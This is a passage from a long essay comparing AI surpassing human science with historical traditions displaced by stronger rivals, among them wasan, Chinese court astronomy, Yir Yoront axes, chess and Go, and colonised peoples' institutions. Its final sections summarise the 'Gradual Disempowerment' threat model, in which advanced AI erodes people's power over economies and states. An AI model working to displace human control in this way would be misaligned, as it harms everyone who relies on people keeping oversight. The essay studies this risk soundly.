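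History so far supports Deng's view. Jordan Ellenberg made much the same point in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, where he compared mathematicians to action heroes outrunning a fireball. Computers took over long calculations, and people stopped regarding those calculations as research. But mathematicians can stay ahead only while there is something people do better than machines, and their past success doesn't show that there always will be. Some mathematicians believe that building new theories is safe from automation. Tsimerman replies that people used to say the same about doing mathematics at all, and then about research.

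The Riemann proof partly supports each of them. Alpöge's account roughly fits Deng's picture, because a human chose the guiding idea and the machine worked out the technique. But some steps in the technique astonished him, and they were more than details. The timing favours Tsimerman. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that another problem on the Clay Institute's list would be solved by the end of 2026.

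Many of the mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI said that even if machines surpassed people at every mathematical task, mathematics wouldn't be "solved", because settling open problems is only one of its purposes. This seems right, and Thurston would have agreed. But it doesn't fund mathematicians' salaries, and a recent White House report already cites AI in mathematics in its case for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions.

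The training of researchers may suffer first. Supervisors usually give graduate students problems that are hard enough to teach them something but easy enough to solve, and AI can increasingly solve these. The people who will have to understand machine proofs in 2040 are learning mathematics now, and they need to work through such problems even if nobody else needs the answers.

### If machines also explain better

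So far AI has been much better at proving theorems than at explaining them. In August Alpöge announced another result, on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a nearly 100-page paper he wrote using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, described the paper to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written". Chiang's metahumans also explain their results poorly, which is why his human scientists still have work to do.

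If Gowers is right that a later model could write the ideal textbook for each reader, people might understand far more of what machines discover, and the gap between verified and understood findings could shrink. Readers would still have to put in the time to understand a proof themselves, but they could spend that time on the ideas instead of on deciphering 60,000 pages.

Mathematicians would also have to guard against explanations that are clear but wrong. A machine might leave out the difficult part, or give a neat account that has little to do with how the proof works, and a reader who felt enlightened would not notice. Mathematicians are unusually well placed to catch this because they can ask for the formal statement behind each sentence of an explanation and have a checker test it. A better test is whether the reader can prove something new by the same method without the machine. Heidari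 and Mohseni similarly say that a community must be able to extend a proof's methods without the machine.

Biologists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. If a machine explained why a drug worked, they would have to test the explanation by experiment, which could take years, and many explanations might fit the same results. They could ask a rival machine to look for faults, as readers did with Masullo's draft, but this helps only if the two machines don't make the same mistakes.

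If metahumans explained their work well, the editor's journal would receive few interpretations, because any subscriber could ask a metahuman instead. The subscribers might understand more of nature than any human scientists before them, as long as they still made the effort to learn.

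## What happened to earlier traditions that were surpassed

The critics in Chiang's story think research on bronze is pointless once steel is for sale. People have often had to decide whether to keep a tradition after someone else found a better way to do the same work, so that view can be tested against several historical cases. One involves axes, which makes it close to the critics' own example.

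### Steel axes in Queensland

The Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of the Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia, used stone axes to cut firewood and build shelters. Only men made and owned the axes. Women and children used them daily but had to borrow them from a husband or an older kinsman, so every loan confirmed the men's authority. The stone came from quarries about 400 miles to the south, through a chain of trading partners who took spears in return.

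Missionaries then handed out steel axes, including to women and young men. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, who did fieldwork in the area from 1933 to 1935, described the results in a 1952 article, reprinted as *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1960). Older men now had to borrow axes from women and boys, and the trading partnerships lost much of their purpose. Each clan's myths accounted for the things that belonged to it, but no myth accounted for the origin of the steel axe. Sharp wrote that the steel axe "is hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system", and he predicted that people would abandon their beliefs altogether.

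Taylor's *Goods and Gods* reports on the check he began in 1968 at Edward River, a mission settlement of about 280 people. The church there had baptised some 270, but attendance at services had collapsed. Children and adults could still recite the totems of their clans, and men still owned the axes, which women had to borrow.

People had extended their myths to account for the newcomers. In one, two brothers set fire to a huge grass hut while everyone was asleep inside, and those who jumped out first, unburnt, became white people. Taylor thinks somebody added those lines to an older story. He once drove a friend from Edward River over Brisbane's largest bridge and mentioned that it was called the Story Bridge, after a Mr Story. To his friend, a "story" was a myth of origin, so the name fully explained the bridge.

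Some traditions did not survive. The last big initiation ceremony at the settlement took place in 1946, and people gave up the rites for increasing food species once a store supplied most of their food. They also invented a ceremony for reopening a house after a death, with dances, some of them modelled on those of the Torres Strait Islanders. They used to abandon such houses, but they couldn't do that with modern government housing.

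Sharp's prediction failed at Edward River, but that is a favourable place to test it. Only some of the Yir Yoront had moved there. The others lived 65 km away at Kowanyama, an older and more mixed mission. Taylor chose Edward River over Kowanyama because the smaller settlement suited his research better. He also reports widespread alcohol abuse and violence at Edward River, for which tradition had no remedy.

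The axe and the beliefs therefore need separate grades. Stone axes survive in museums and descriptions, the lowest of the five grades, and the critics in Chiang's story would say they belong there. The beliefs and ceremonies were still a living practice in 1988. People had wanted the steel axes and, by Taylor's account, had invited the mission at Edward River to secure a supply of European goods, but they did not control the land or the government.

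### Eclipse contests at the Chinese court

Astronomers at the Chinese court found it hard to defend their methods against more accurate ones, because anyone could see whether their predictions were right. The Directorate of Astronomy calculated the calendar and predicted eclipses, and a bad prediction embarrassed the dynasty. In June 1629 the Directorate mistimed an eclipse. Xu Guangqi, a senior official and Christian convert, had predicted it more accurately with European methods, and the emperor let him set up a new office with the help of Jesuit missionaries. In 1644, after the Qing dynasty took Beijing, the Jesuit Adam Schall won another eclipse prediction contest, and the new rulers put him in charge of the Directorate.

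The scholar Yang Guangxian objected that it was better for China to have no good calendar than to have Westerners. In the 1660s he got Schall imprisoned, the government executed five Chinese Christian astronomers, and Yang took over the Directorate. A few years later the young Kangxi emperor had both sides predict the length of a noon shadow. The Jesuit Ferdinand Verbiest predicted it correctly, and Yang lost his post. Europeans worked at the Directorate until the 1830s.

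The new calendar kept its Chinese form. It still followed the Moon as well as the Sun and listed lucky days, as printed calendars in China often do today. But the old ways of calculating it survived only as texts for historians. The emperor had chosen the new methods, and the astronomers had no other employer.

The Jesuits also decided what the Chinese learned. Since 1616 their Church had forbidden Catholics to teach as fact that the Earth circles the Sun, so they taught Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. A clear account of Copernicus's system reached the court only around 1760. Chiang's human scientists similarly depend on metahumans for what they learn, but Chinese astronomers could check a prediction against the sky themselves.

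### Wasan

Wasan was the mathematics that developed in Japan from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, while the country was largely closed to foreigners. In 1872 the government decided that the new public schools would teach Western arithmetic instead of wasan. According to the National Diet Library's *Chapter 6. Epilogue*, the government kept only the abacus, for which there was no good alternative.

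Wasan was partly a practical tool before a better one replaced it. Sakuma Yōken ran a wasan school in rural Fukushima, and his students took the measurements for a canal that carried lake water to barren land, according to *Teacher and Traveler Sakuma Yōken*. But Ueno writes in *From Wasan to Yozan* that serious mathematics had little use in that period beyond surveying and the calendar, and that many farmers were interested in mathematics, even in small villages.

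Most people who practiced wasan, Japan's traditional mathematics, did it for pleasure. Masters charged for teaching and licensed their best students to teach, much as in flower arranging. The National Diet Library's *Chapter 3. Master Institution* describes schools where one team set problems, the other answered them, and the winners moved up a stage. People also hung painted wooden tablets with geometry problems, called *sangaku*, in temples and shrines. *Classical Calculations* describes one from 1865 with a problem credited to a 16-year-old girl. The school of one master, Sakuma, enrolled more than 2,100 students over the years, about a tenth of them female.

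Wasan had its own public and money and plenty of recruits, but it still faded. *In Pursuit of Futility?* (Karaisl, 2026) argues that it might have remained dominant if the government had not demoted it. People outside mathematics pressed for the change because they wanted Western technology. According to MacTutor's *The Mathematical Association of Tokyo*, 82 of the 114 members of the Tokyo Mathematical Society, founded in 1877, came from wasan. Ten years later, a wasan mathematician complained that the share had dropped to about 20%. He and others founded a rival association with its own journal, but it was only a club for people without university posts. Some of its members turned to writing the history of their subject.

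Many wasan teachers learned elementary Western arithmetic and taught it in the new schools until younger teachers with a purely Western training took over. Sakuma had begun even earlier. He encountered European mathematics in Nagasaki in the winter of 1858–59 and then gave it about half of his lesson time. These teachers kept their income, and their pupils learned mathematics that engineers could use, but as a result hardly anyone trained successors in wasan.

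Wasan lasted longest where Western mathematics had not arrived. Private wasan schools survived in parts of northern and central Japan into the Showa era, which began in 1926, because many children there couldn't continue past elementary school. Today a preservation society looks after Sakuma's legacy, which puts wasan at the second grade at best. Karaisl objects to judging wasan by how close it came to Western mathematics, since many of its practitioners considered it an art and weren't pursuing that goal. This is a good reason not to call wasan a failure, but the ministry that wrote the timetable did judge it by that standard.

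### Chinese and Indian medicine

Physicians of traditional Chinese and Indian medicine kept their patients. In 1929 a Chinese government health conference approved a plan to phase out traditional medicine. Practitioners organised a national protest in Shanghai, and the government backed down. The Communist government later gave them hospitals and, from 1956, colleges. China's traditional-medicine hospitals and clinics now report more than a billion visits a year. In India, the British stopped teaching Indian medicine at government institutions in Calcutta in 1835. Practitioners of Ayurveda, the best-known Indian system, founded their own colleges, and since independence the state has regulated and supported them. India now has more than 400 Ayurvedic colleges and has had a ministry for traditional medicine since 2014.

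Both traditions reach at least the fourth grade, though the state now has a large influence on how they operate. They have also changed a good deal, and their students learn anatomy and much else from Western medicine.

The survival of traditional medicine is not evidence that most of its treatments work. An emperor could see that an eclipse came later than predicted, but a patient who recovers can't tell whether the herbs helped, so traditional doctors never faced a public contest like Verbiest's. They also offered long consultations and familiar explanations, which patients valued whether or not the medicine worked.

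Still, the older tradition sometimes held something the newer one lacked. Around 1970 the Chinese pharmacologist Tu Youyou was searching old remedies for a malaria drug. A fourth-century handbook recommended soaking sweet wormwood in water and wringing out the juice, without heating it. This made Tu suspect that heat destroyed the active substance, so she extracted it at a low temperature. The resulting drug, artemisinin, has saved millions of lives. Chiang's editor hopes for discoveries of this kind. But turning the recipe into a drug took modern chemistry and clinical trials, and Tu could have found the recipe in the handbook even if nobody had practised Chinese medicine for centuries.

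### Navigation without instruments

Polynesian navigators crossed thousands of miles of ocean by the stars, the swells and the flight of birds. European ships carried people more reliably, some colonial governments restricted long canoe voyages, and by 1970 nobody in Hawaii could navigate in the old way. The skill survived elsewhere in the Pacific, including on Satawal, an island in Micronesia, where Mau Piailug learned it from his grandfather.

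In 1976 Piailug guided *Hōkūleʻa*, a replica of an ancient double canoe, from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. The voyage covered about 2,500 miles in about a month, and thousands of people met the canoe in Tahiti. Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian who trained with Piailug, navigated the same route in 1980. Piailug had agreed to teach outsiders partly because young people at home were losing interest. Navigators have since trained crews in many parts of the Pacific, reviving the practice.

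Traditional Pacific navigation barely survived. The tradition Hawaiians revived is partly Micronesian, because they had to learn from a Micronesian navigator and work out some of the rest with the help of a planetarium. By Henrich's reasoning, a skill this hard needs many learners, and nobody knows how much the last few masters had already lost.

The value of canoe navigation now lies in who does it and how, like the grandmother's recipes in Bostrom's example. Satellite navigation is better for moving cargo, but nobody revived canoe navigation for that purpose, so better instruments don't make it less valuable.

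### Chess and Go after the engines

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Neither defeat involved conquest or religious conversion, so these games come closest to what Chiang's editor describes.

Chess has flourished. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in late 2022 and 200 million in 2025, although many accounts must be idle. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* helped drive this growth. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, less than the $3 million Kasparov and Karpov played for in 1990, which would be over $7 million in 2024 dollars. But there are also new sources of money, such as the Esports World Cup, which offered $1.5 million for chess in 2025.

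The outcome for Go has been more mixed. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes both sadness at AlphaGo's victory and a burst of public interest, with new books on the theory it inspired. The winner of the Ing Cup, one of the richest tournaments, still gets $400,000, the same as in 1988, though inflation has cut its value by more than half. Myongji University in South Korea, which had offered a Go degree since 1997, decided to stop admitting students to the course from 2025. In Japan the number of players had been falling for decades before AlphaGo, so the program is not to blame for all of this.

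A tradition can survive being surpassed even if some of its best members no longer see a reason to continue. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", meaning AI. He had also fallen out with the Korean Go association, but there is no reason to doubt his explanation.

Competitive chess and Go depend on rules that ban help from engines. Under the international chess federation's rules, a player caught with a phone in the playing area can lose the game, and arbiters at top events scan players with metal detectors. In 2019 the federation banned a grandmaster for six years after someone photographed him using a phone in a toilet during a tournament. South Korea's Go association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year in 2020 because she had used AI in an online game. Players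 accept such rules because tournaments exist to find the best human player, and the best move has no use outside the game.

### What professional Go players learned

Professional Go players train with programs they may not consult during games. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on play using 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo, a strong Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo would have chosen. Each move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 50% chance when KataGo's gave 52% scored 98.

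Scores rose suddenly after AlphaGo's win, by an average of about 0.6 percentage points a move. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add together, the chance of beating an opponent who has not improved rises by about 18 percentage points.

Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero, the players seem to have learned something they could use in new positions, rather than just memorising the engine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation in several ways. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence never seen before. Replies made just after an opponent left the engine's preferred line had improved too.

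Shin and colleagues also found that players departed from known sequences earlier in the game after AlphaGo, and they suggest that this novelty may have improved play. Their figures support a more modest claim, that the first new move in a game became much less of a disadvantage but was still slightly worse on average than other moves. It scored 0.61 points below other moves before AlphaGo and about 0.09 below afterwards. The study had no comparison group, since every professional could learn about AlphaGo, and the researchers leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

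Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied style in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, which they call strategic tension. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled than before and play more like the engines. General improvement doesn't explain this, because stronger amateurs create less tension than beginners do. The rise peaked in 2016–19 but began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues note that programs such as Crazy Stone were appearing then, but Crazy Stone still needed a head start of seven or eight stones to beat a professional in 2008, so professionals can hardly have been imitating it. Something else must have started the change, even if AlphaGo sped it up.

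Chess players who learn from the same AI may come to play more alike. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports a survey of chess experts in which 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences of style, though all of them said surprise still matters between humans. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a study of how chess players use AI feedback, also finds their play becoming more alike and warns that AI alone is unlikely to close the gap between strong and weak players. Play can become both more novel and more uniform, because players may all abandon older approaches for the same new ones.

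### The four features compared

The cases differ in whether people judged the tradition only by its output, whether it had its own audience and money, whether new people kept joining, and whether its members controlled the change.

| Tradition | Output alone? | Own public and money? | Recruits? | Members in control? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods of Chinese court astronomy | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
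| Yir Yoront stone axes | Mostly | No | No | Partly | 1 |
| Wasan | In schools, yes | Yes, at first | Fewer after 1872 | No | 2 |
| Yir Yoront beliefs | No | A public, little money | Yes | Partly | 3 |
| Polynesian navigation | Once, but not now | Since the 1970s | Stopped, then resumed | Only of the revival | 3 |
| Chinese and Indian medicine | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4 |
| Chess and Go | No | Yes | Yes in chess, less clearly in Go | Yes | 4 |

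Whether a tradition still has recruits matches its grade most closely, but this is almost true by definition, since a living practice is one that trains newcomers. The first column shows a more useful pattern. When the only customers were people who wanted a correct eclipse prediction or a sharp edge, the old way of producing it ended up in a museum. The critics in Chiang's story are right about those cases.

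The decline of wasan, Japan's traditional mathematics, shows that having other sources of value isn't enough for a surpassed tradition to survive. Amateurs could have kept enjoying its geometry problems, as chess players enjoy theirs. But the government controlled the schools, and children who learned Western mathematics there had less reason to learn a second kind. When China's government planned to phase out traditional medicine in 1929, traditional doctors stopped the plan because they had an organisation that could protest and patients who would miss them.

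### Whether science is more like chess or wasan

People follow science partly because they are interested in the people who do it. Newspapers reported that Masullo had spent nearly twelve years on his draft proof, and nobody would have cared how long a machine had worked on it. Competition mathematics is already like chess. AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and teenagers still compete there against each other.

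An audience like that of chess could pay for very little of science. Governments and companies spend well over two trillion dollars a year on research and development, nearly all of it to get results. Such an audience might support theorists, who need little more than a salary, but not a particle collider that costs billions. In its funding, science resembles wasan, the traditional Japanese mathematics, after 1872, when the ministry wanted practical results such as bridges and did not care which mathematics produced them.

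The rule that protects chess would also do harm in science. A laboratory that refused a malaria drug discovered by a machine would let people die, while a player who ignores an engine's advice risks only losing a game. Researchers could still keep machines out of training and examinations, as Heidari and Mohseni recommend.

Another difference between chess and science is suspense. A game between two grandmasters can be thrilling even though a phone could beat both, because neither player knows what the other will do. Scientists are trying to learn how nature works, and if a machine has already published the answer, a race to find it again loses most of its suspense. Some people would still enjoy the work for its method, but probably not enough to fill a university.

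Science could therefore split as wasan did. Enjoyable, inexpensive fields might survive as serious pastimes, with masters, contests and a paying public. Expensive fields would go to whoever got results, unless people kept control of the budgets and chose to fund understanding as well as results. The wasan case suggests this split could be unstable, because a pastime draws on people who learned the basics at school.

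### Cases that left no record

These cases are a biased sample. Traditions that vanished completely left historians nothing to write about, and most of those they discuss had someone who cared enough to keep records. Scholars of wasan rushed to copy manuscripts as their subject declined, and one of them collected nearly 15,000 books. Even so, Karaisl cites a count of just over 900 surviving *sangaku* tablets and at least 1,500 lost ones known from written records, which means more than 60% of the known tablets are gone. Nobody can count those that went unrecorded. If whole traditions disappear as tablets do, the true odds of survival are worse than the table suggests. The table also has only seven rows, few enough to fit many explanations.

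Whether a tradition appears to have survived also depends on when an observer looks. Sharp saw the Yir Yoront at a bad moment, and anyone who surveyed Hawaii in 1970 would have declared navigation there dead. Observers can also be too optimistic. In 1893, 21 years after the school reform, Sakuma's students were still hanging *sangaku* in temples, and a visitor could reasonably have concluded that wasan was doing well. The same caution applies to chess and Go, which in 2026 are only 29 years past Deep Blue and ten years past AlphaGo, respectively.

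### Human rivals and machines

Except in games such as chess, the rival to a tradition was always another group of people, which made it more dangerous in some ways than a chess engine. Missionaries wanted converts, colonial governments wanted land, and Japan's ministers wanted their country to be as strong as the ones threatening it. An intelligence without such aims might leave people alone, as chess engines have left chess players alone.

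People could join a rival tradition when their rivals were also human. A teacher of wasan, traditional Japanese mathematics, could learn Western arithmetic and earn a living from it, and his grandchildren could become professors of Western mathematics. Nainoa Thompson could learn from the Micronesian navigator Mau Piailug because they had the same kind of eyes and memory. The human scientists in Ted Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science" can't join the metahumans in this way, because it is too late for them to receive the gene therapy.

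A separate human tradition is easier to keep when the rival is non-human, because everyone can tell the two apart. Chess can bar engines because nobody mistakes a program for a human player. Japan could hardly have kept a separate tradition for mathematicians who had never heard of calculus, and most of them would have wanted to hear about it. The gradual therapy that Chiang's editor hopes for would blur the line between human and non-human, since somebody would have to decide how far a player could upgrade and still compete.

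## When a weaker culture keeps its institutions

Chess players can ban engines because their own federation makes the rules and engines cannot contest them. Peoples who live beside a stronger power rarely have that much control. They may keep their songs and their language while outsiders run their courts, tax their land and decide what their children learn. A culture that also controls its own courts, taxes and schools has reached the fourth of the five grades of survival. Few weaker countries reached it in the nineteenth century, when European powers and the United States were taking over much of the world.

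### Siam, Japan, Hawaii and the Māori

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. An 1855 treaty with Britain limited its import duties to 3% and exempted British subjects from its courts. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its lands east of the Mekong. It had lost more territory by 1909, but it kept its king and the centre of the country. Britain and France agreed in 1896 not to send troops into the central river basin without each other's consent, because each preferred to border Siam rather than the other. King Chulalongkorn rebuilt the courts and the provincial government on European models. He hired advisers from several competing countries, and his chief adviser in the 1890s came from Belgium, which had no colonies in Asia.

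The United States used warships to push Japan into similar treaties in the 1850s. After 1868, Japan's new government modelled its navy on Britain's, its constitution largely on Prussia's and much of its civil law on French and German codes. It paid foreign experts very high salaries and replaced them as soon as it had trained enough Japanese. Foreigners lost their exemption from Japanese courts in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. The state survived partly by giving up much of the old culture, including the samurai class and the teaching of traditional Japanese mathematics (wasan).

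Hawaii borrowed just as eagerly. The kingdom had a written constitution by 1840, and Britain and France recognised its independence in 1843. It also had law courts, newspapers in Hawaiian and, by the late 1880s, electric light in the royal palace, a few years before the White House. In 1887 an armed group, mostly of white residents, made the king sign a constitution that took away most of his power and gave many foreigners the vote. In 1893 a similar group overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani while about 160 American marines and sailors stood by in Honolulu. The United States annexed the islands five years later.

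The Māori of New Zealand lost their independence but later recovered some authority. In 1840 more than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. In the English text they gave up sovereignty, but in the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they gave up only *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and kept full chiefly authority over their lands. The colonial government later fought some of the tribes and confiscated more than a million hectares. In 1877 the chief justice called the treaty "a simple nullity".

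Māori kept appealing to the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1975, after years of protest, Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear their complaints, and in 1985 it let the tribunal consider wrongs going back to 1840. Tribes have since received land, money and fishing rights, and Māori run schools that teach in their own language. But in most cases the tribunal can only make recommendations, and Parliament can still change the law. In 2025 Parliament voted 112 to 11 against a bill to redefine the treaty's principles.

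### What the stronger power wanted

Hawaii shows that borrowing quickly is not enough for a weaker culture to keep its institutions. By 1890 epidemics had helped to reduce the Native Hawaiian population to about 40,000, including people of mixed descent, while Japan had about 40 million people. Hawaii also borrowed less selectively than Japan, which barred foreigners from owning land until the 1920s. Hawaii let foreigners buy land from 1850, and sugar planters became rich enough to challenge the king.

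Rivalry between the powers protected Siam for longer than it protected Hawaii. After an 1875 treaty let Hawaiian sugar into the United States duty-free, the kingdom depended on one buyer, and no other power was willing to fight to protect it. A singleton like the one Bostrom proposes would have no rivals, so a weaker culture could not play it off against anyone.

A stronger power has a reason to leave a people's institutions running if it wants their cooperation, but those institutions are in the way if it wants their land. Dippel (2011) notes in *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* that Native Americans lost their importance to the US government as allies after the War of 1812, while settlers' demand for land kept growing. By the 1820s the government had become increasingly hostile. But the Pueblo villages of New Mexico stood in desert that few settlers wanted, and the government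 simply turned the villages into reservations.

Isolation protects a weaker people until a stronger power finds a use for the place where they live. Hawaii's position in the middle of the Pacific kept other countries away for centuries and then made it attractive as a naval base. A superior intelligence could use the land and energy that humans hold, so humans would be safer if it also needed something from them that it could not take.

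Agreements and court rulings depend on who enforces them. According to *Reservations and Federal Power*, treaties guaranteed American tribes their land for ever, along with health care and education, and the United States failed to honour them. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In 1838 soldiers drove most of the Cherokee west.

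The Treaty of Waitangi was nearly as useless for a century, but it gave Māori a text to argue from when judges and voters became willing to listen. For the treaty to become useful, the stronger side had to change its attitude, and Māori had to survive as a people who still wanted what it promised.

### Governments that fit the people they govern

A people's own government can work badly because outsiders designed it. Many American tribes have constitutions that follow a federal template from the 1930s. According to Dippel, the template gave tribal councils control over both lawmaking and the courts, without the usual checks. The lack of checks mattered more after the 1970s, when the federal government began giving tribes more power over their own affairs.

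Cornell and Kalt (1995), in *Where Does Economic Development Really Come From?*, compared Apache and Sioux reservations under these constitutions. They argue that a government works when it matches what its people already consider legitimate. The template suited Apaches, who were used to strong individual leaders, but not the Sioux, whose bands had governed themselves through councils that divided power among several people. Begay and Cornell, in *What Is Cultural Match and Why Is it So Important?*, contrast the White Mountain Apache, who have done well, with the Oglala Sioux of Pine Ridge, who have not, despite having nearly identical institutions.

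Figures for 1989 from Cornell and Kalt (2003), in *Reloading the Dice*, show how large the difference was.

| Reservation | Adults with income over $7,000 | Total unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cochiti Pueblo | 43% | 22% |
| White Mountain Apache | 33% | 21% |
| Mescalero Apache | 18% | 58% |
| San Carlos Apache | 16% | 66% |
| Pine Ridge Sioux | 21% | 73% |
| Rosebud Sioux | 4% | 93% |
| All reservation Indians | 24% | 48% |

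The White Mountain Apache did far better than either Sioux reservation, but the other two Apache reservations did poorly, so a match with Apache tradition can't be the whole explanation. Cochiti Pueblo, a New Mexico village that governs itself by custom without a written constitution, fits the theory better.

*Where's the Glue?* (Cornell and Kalt 2000), a later statistical study, found little evidence that natural resources or education decided which tribal economies took off. The deciding factor was a constitution that separated powers and matched the tribe's own norms. The weakness of this work is that researchers have to judge what counts as a match, and knowing which tribes prospered may lead them to see a match in the successful ones. Culture alone seems to explain little. Among eighty western tribes, cultural traits from before the reservations had no measurable effect on average income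 in 1990.

### Bands forced to share a government

Dippel's measurements, from Native American reservations, are more definite. Many tribes consisted of bands that spoke the same language but governed themselves separately. When the government created reservations in the nineteenth century, it put some of these bands together to free more land for settlers and save on administration. The Mescalero reservation, for example, combined three Apache bands, while the Jicarilla Apache got their own reservation.

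Of the 182 reservations in the 2011 version of the study, 80 contained separate bands that had been forced together. Income per person in 2000 averaged $8,195 on those reservations and $12,198 on the others. The gap was still about 30% after Dippel accounted for differences in location, size, resources and casinos. It also held between reservations of the same tribe, which the published version confirms (Dippel 2014).

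Perhaps weaker bands were less able to resist being combined, and would have been poorer anyway. Dippel tested this using the mining rushes of the period. Gold or silver on a band's ancestral land gave the government a stronger reason to move the band onto a shared reservation. Because North American tribes didn't mine, the deposits had nothing to do with how capable a band was. The estimates based on mining agreed with the other estimates.

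The timing also supports his explanation, since old divisions did most harm once reservation governments had power worth fighting over. The gap was small in 1990, shortly after the federal government had given them more power, and growth during the 1990s accounts for two-thirds of the gap in 2000. But the main result therefore depends heavily on one decade. Dippel also leaves out seven reservations that combined different tribes, and these had above-average incomes. He suggests that those tribes may have been on unusually good terms, which is possible but hard to check.

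These results suggest that even a benevolent superior intelligence might not protect human self-government. It could do a great deal of damage without meaning to if it gave all of humanity a single government because that was easier to deal with.

### Community control and youth suicide

*Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) examines suicide in the 196 First Nations communities, or bands, of British Columbia. Between 1987 and 1992, about 108 in every 100,000 Native people aged 15 to 24 died by suicide each year, compared with 24 in every 100,000 young people in the province as a whole. Yet 111 of the 196 bands had no youth suicides in that period.

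Chandler and Lalonde then checked each band for six markers of what they call cultural continuity: a measure of self-government, efforts to secure title to its land, control of its schools, control of its health services, control of its police and fire services, and a building for cultural activities. *Cultural Continuity as a Protective Factor Against Suicide in First Nations Youth* describes these as steps to preserve a community's past and control its civic future. Bands with more of the markers had much lower youth suicide rates. The rate was about 138 per 100,000 a year in bands with none of the markers and zero in bands with all six.

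The number of bands without youth suicides is close to what chance would produce. The published rates imply about 500 people per band, of whom perhaps 100 were aged 15 to 24. If every young person had faced the same risk, about 58% of bands that size would have gone five years without a youth suicide, and 57% did. Chandler and Lalonde answer this objection by grouping the bands into 29 tribal councils, six of which had no youth suicides. If the councils were equal in size, we would expect fewer than one such council by chance, but their sizes differed.

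The link with the six markers is better evidence, but it doesn't show which came first. A community with less despair may find it easier to run a school or pursue a land claim, so the link doesn't prove that handing over control of a fire station saves lives. Still, the study gives a reason other than wealth or national pride to care about the fourth grade of survival.

### Gradual disempowerment

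All three studies compare communities under the same stronger power, so they can show what self-government is worth but not why that power would allow it. *American Indian Self-Determination* (Cornell and Kalt, 2010) attributes the US policy of tribal self-government to a political equilibrium that had lasted four decades under both parties. The most serious argument about AI and human institutions is that advanced AI would upset such equilibria everywhere.

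Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set it out in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, though far from perfectly.
2. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without people.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
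4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The damage spreads, because money can buy political influence and politics can bring in more money.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

A government that relies on income tax needs citizens who earn money, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. A government that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly, and soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. Household spending makes up about 70% of American output, and people can spend because most of them work. Ideas and works of art have likewise needed human audiences to survive.

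Some states already depend less on their people because most of their revenue comes from sources such as oil. Political scientists call these rentier states. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without bargaining with taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state would have even less reason to listen to its people if it were funded by taxes on AI companies and its police and army were largely automated.

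This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in command fears losing a war. The obvious remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supported everyone who lost their job, people would eat, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder version of this future to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider contacts than ever, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

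### Can institutions outlast the need for people?

Rentier states are weaker evidence than they first appear. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. So an institution may survive after losing one of the needs that supported it. But Norway is only a partial test, because the state still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

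States also look after many people who produce nothing, such as the very old and the severely disabled, partly because voters love these people and expect to grow old themselves. Machines would have neither reason unless someone gave them one.

In a 2009 post, *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson argued that people could live among superior machines like pensioners who retire to a foreign country. Pensioners need the locals to respect their property, but not to share their values or want their labour. Machines would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law protected human property, breaking it would be dangerous for the machines too.

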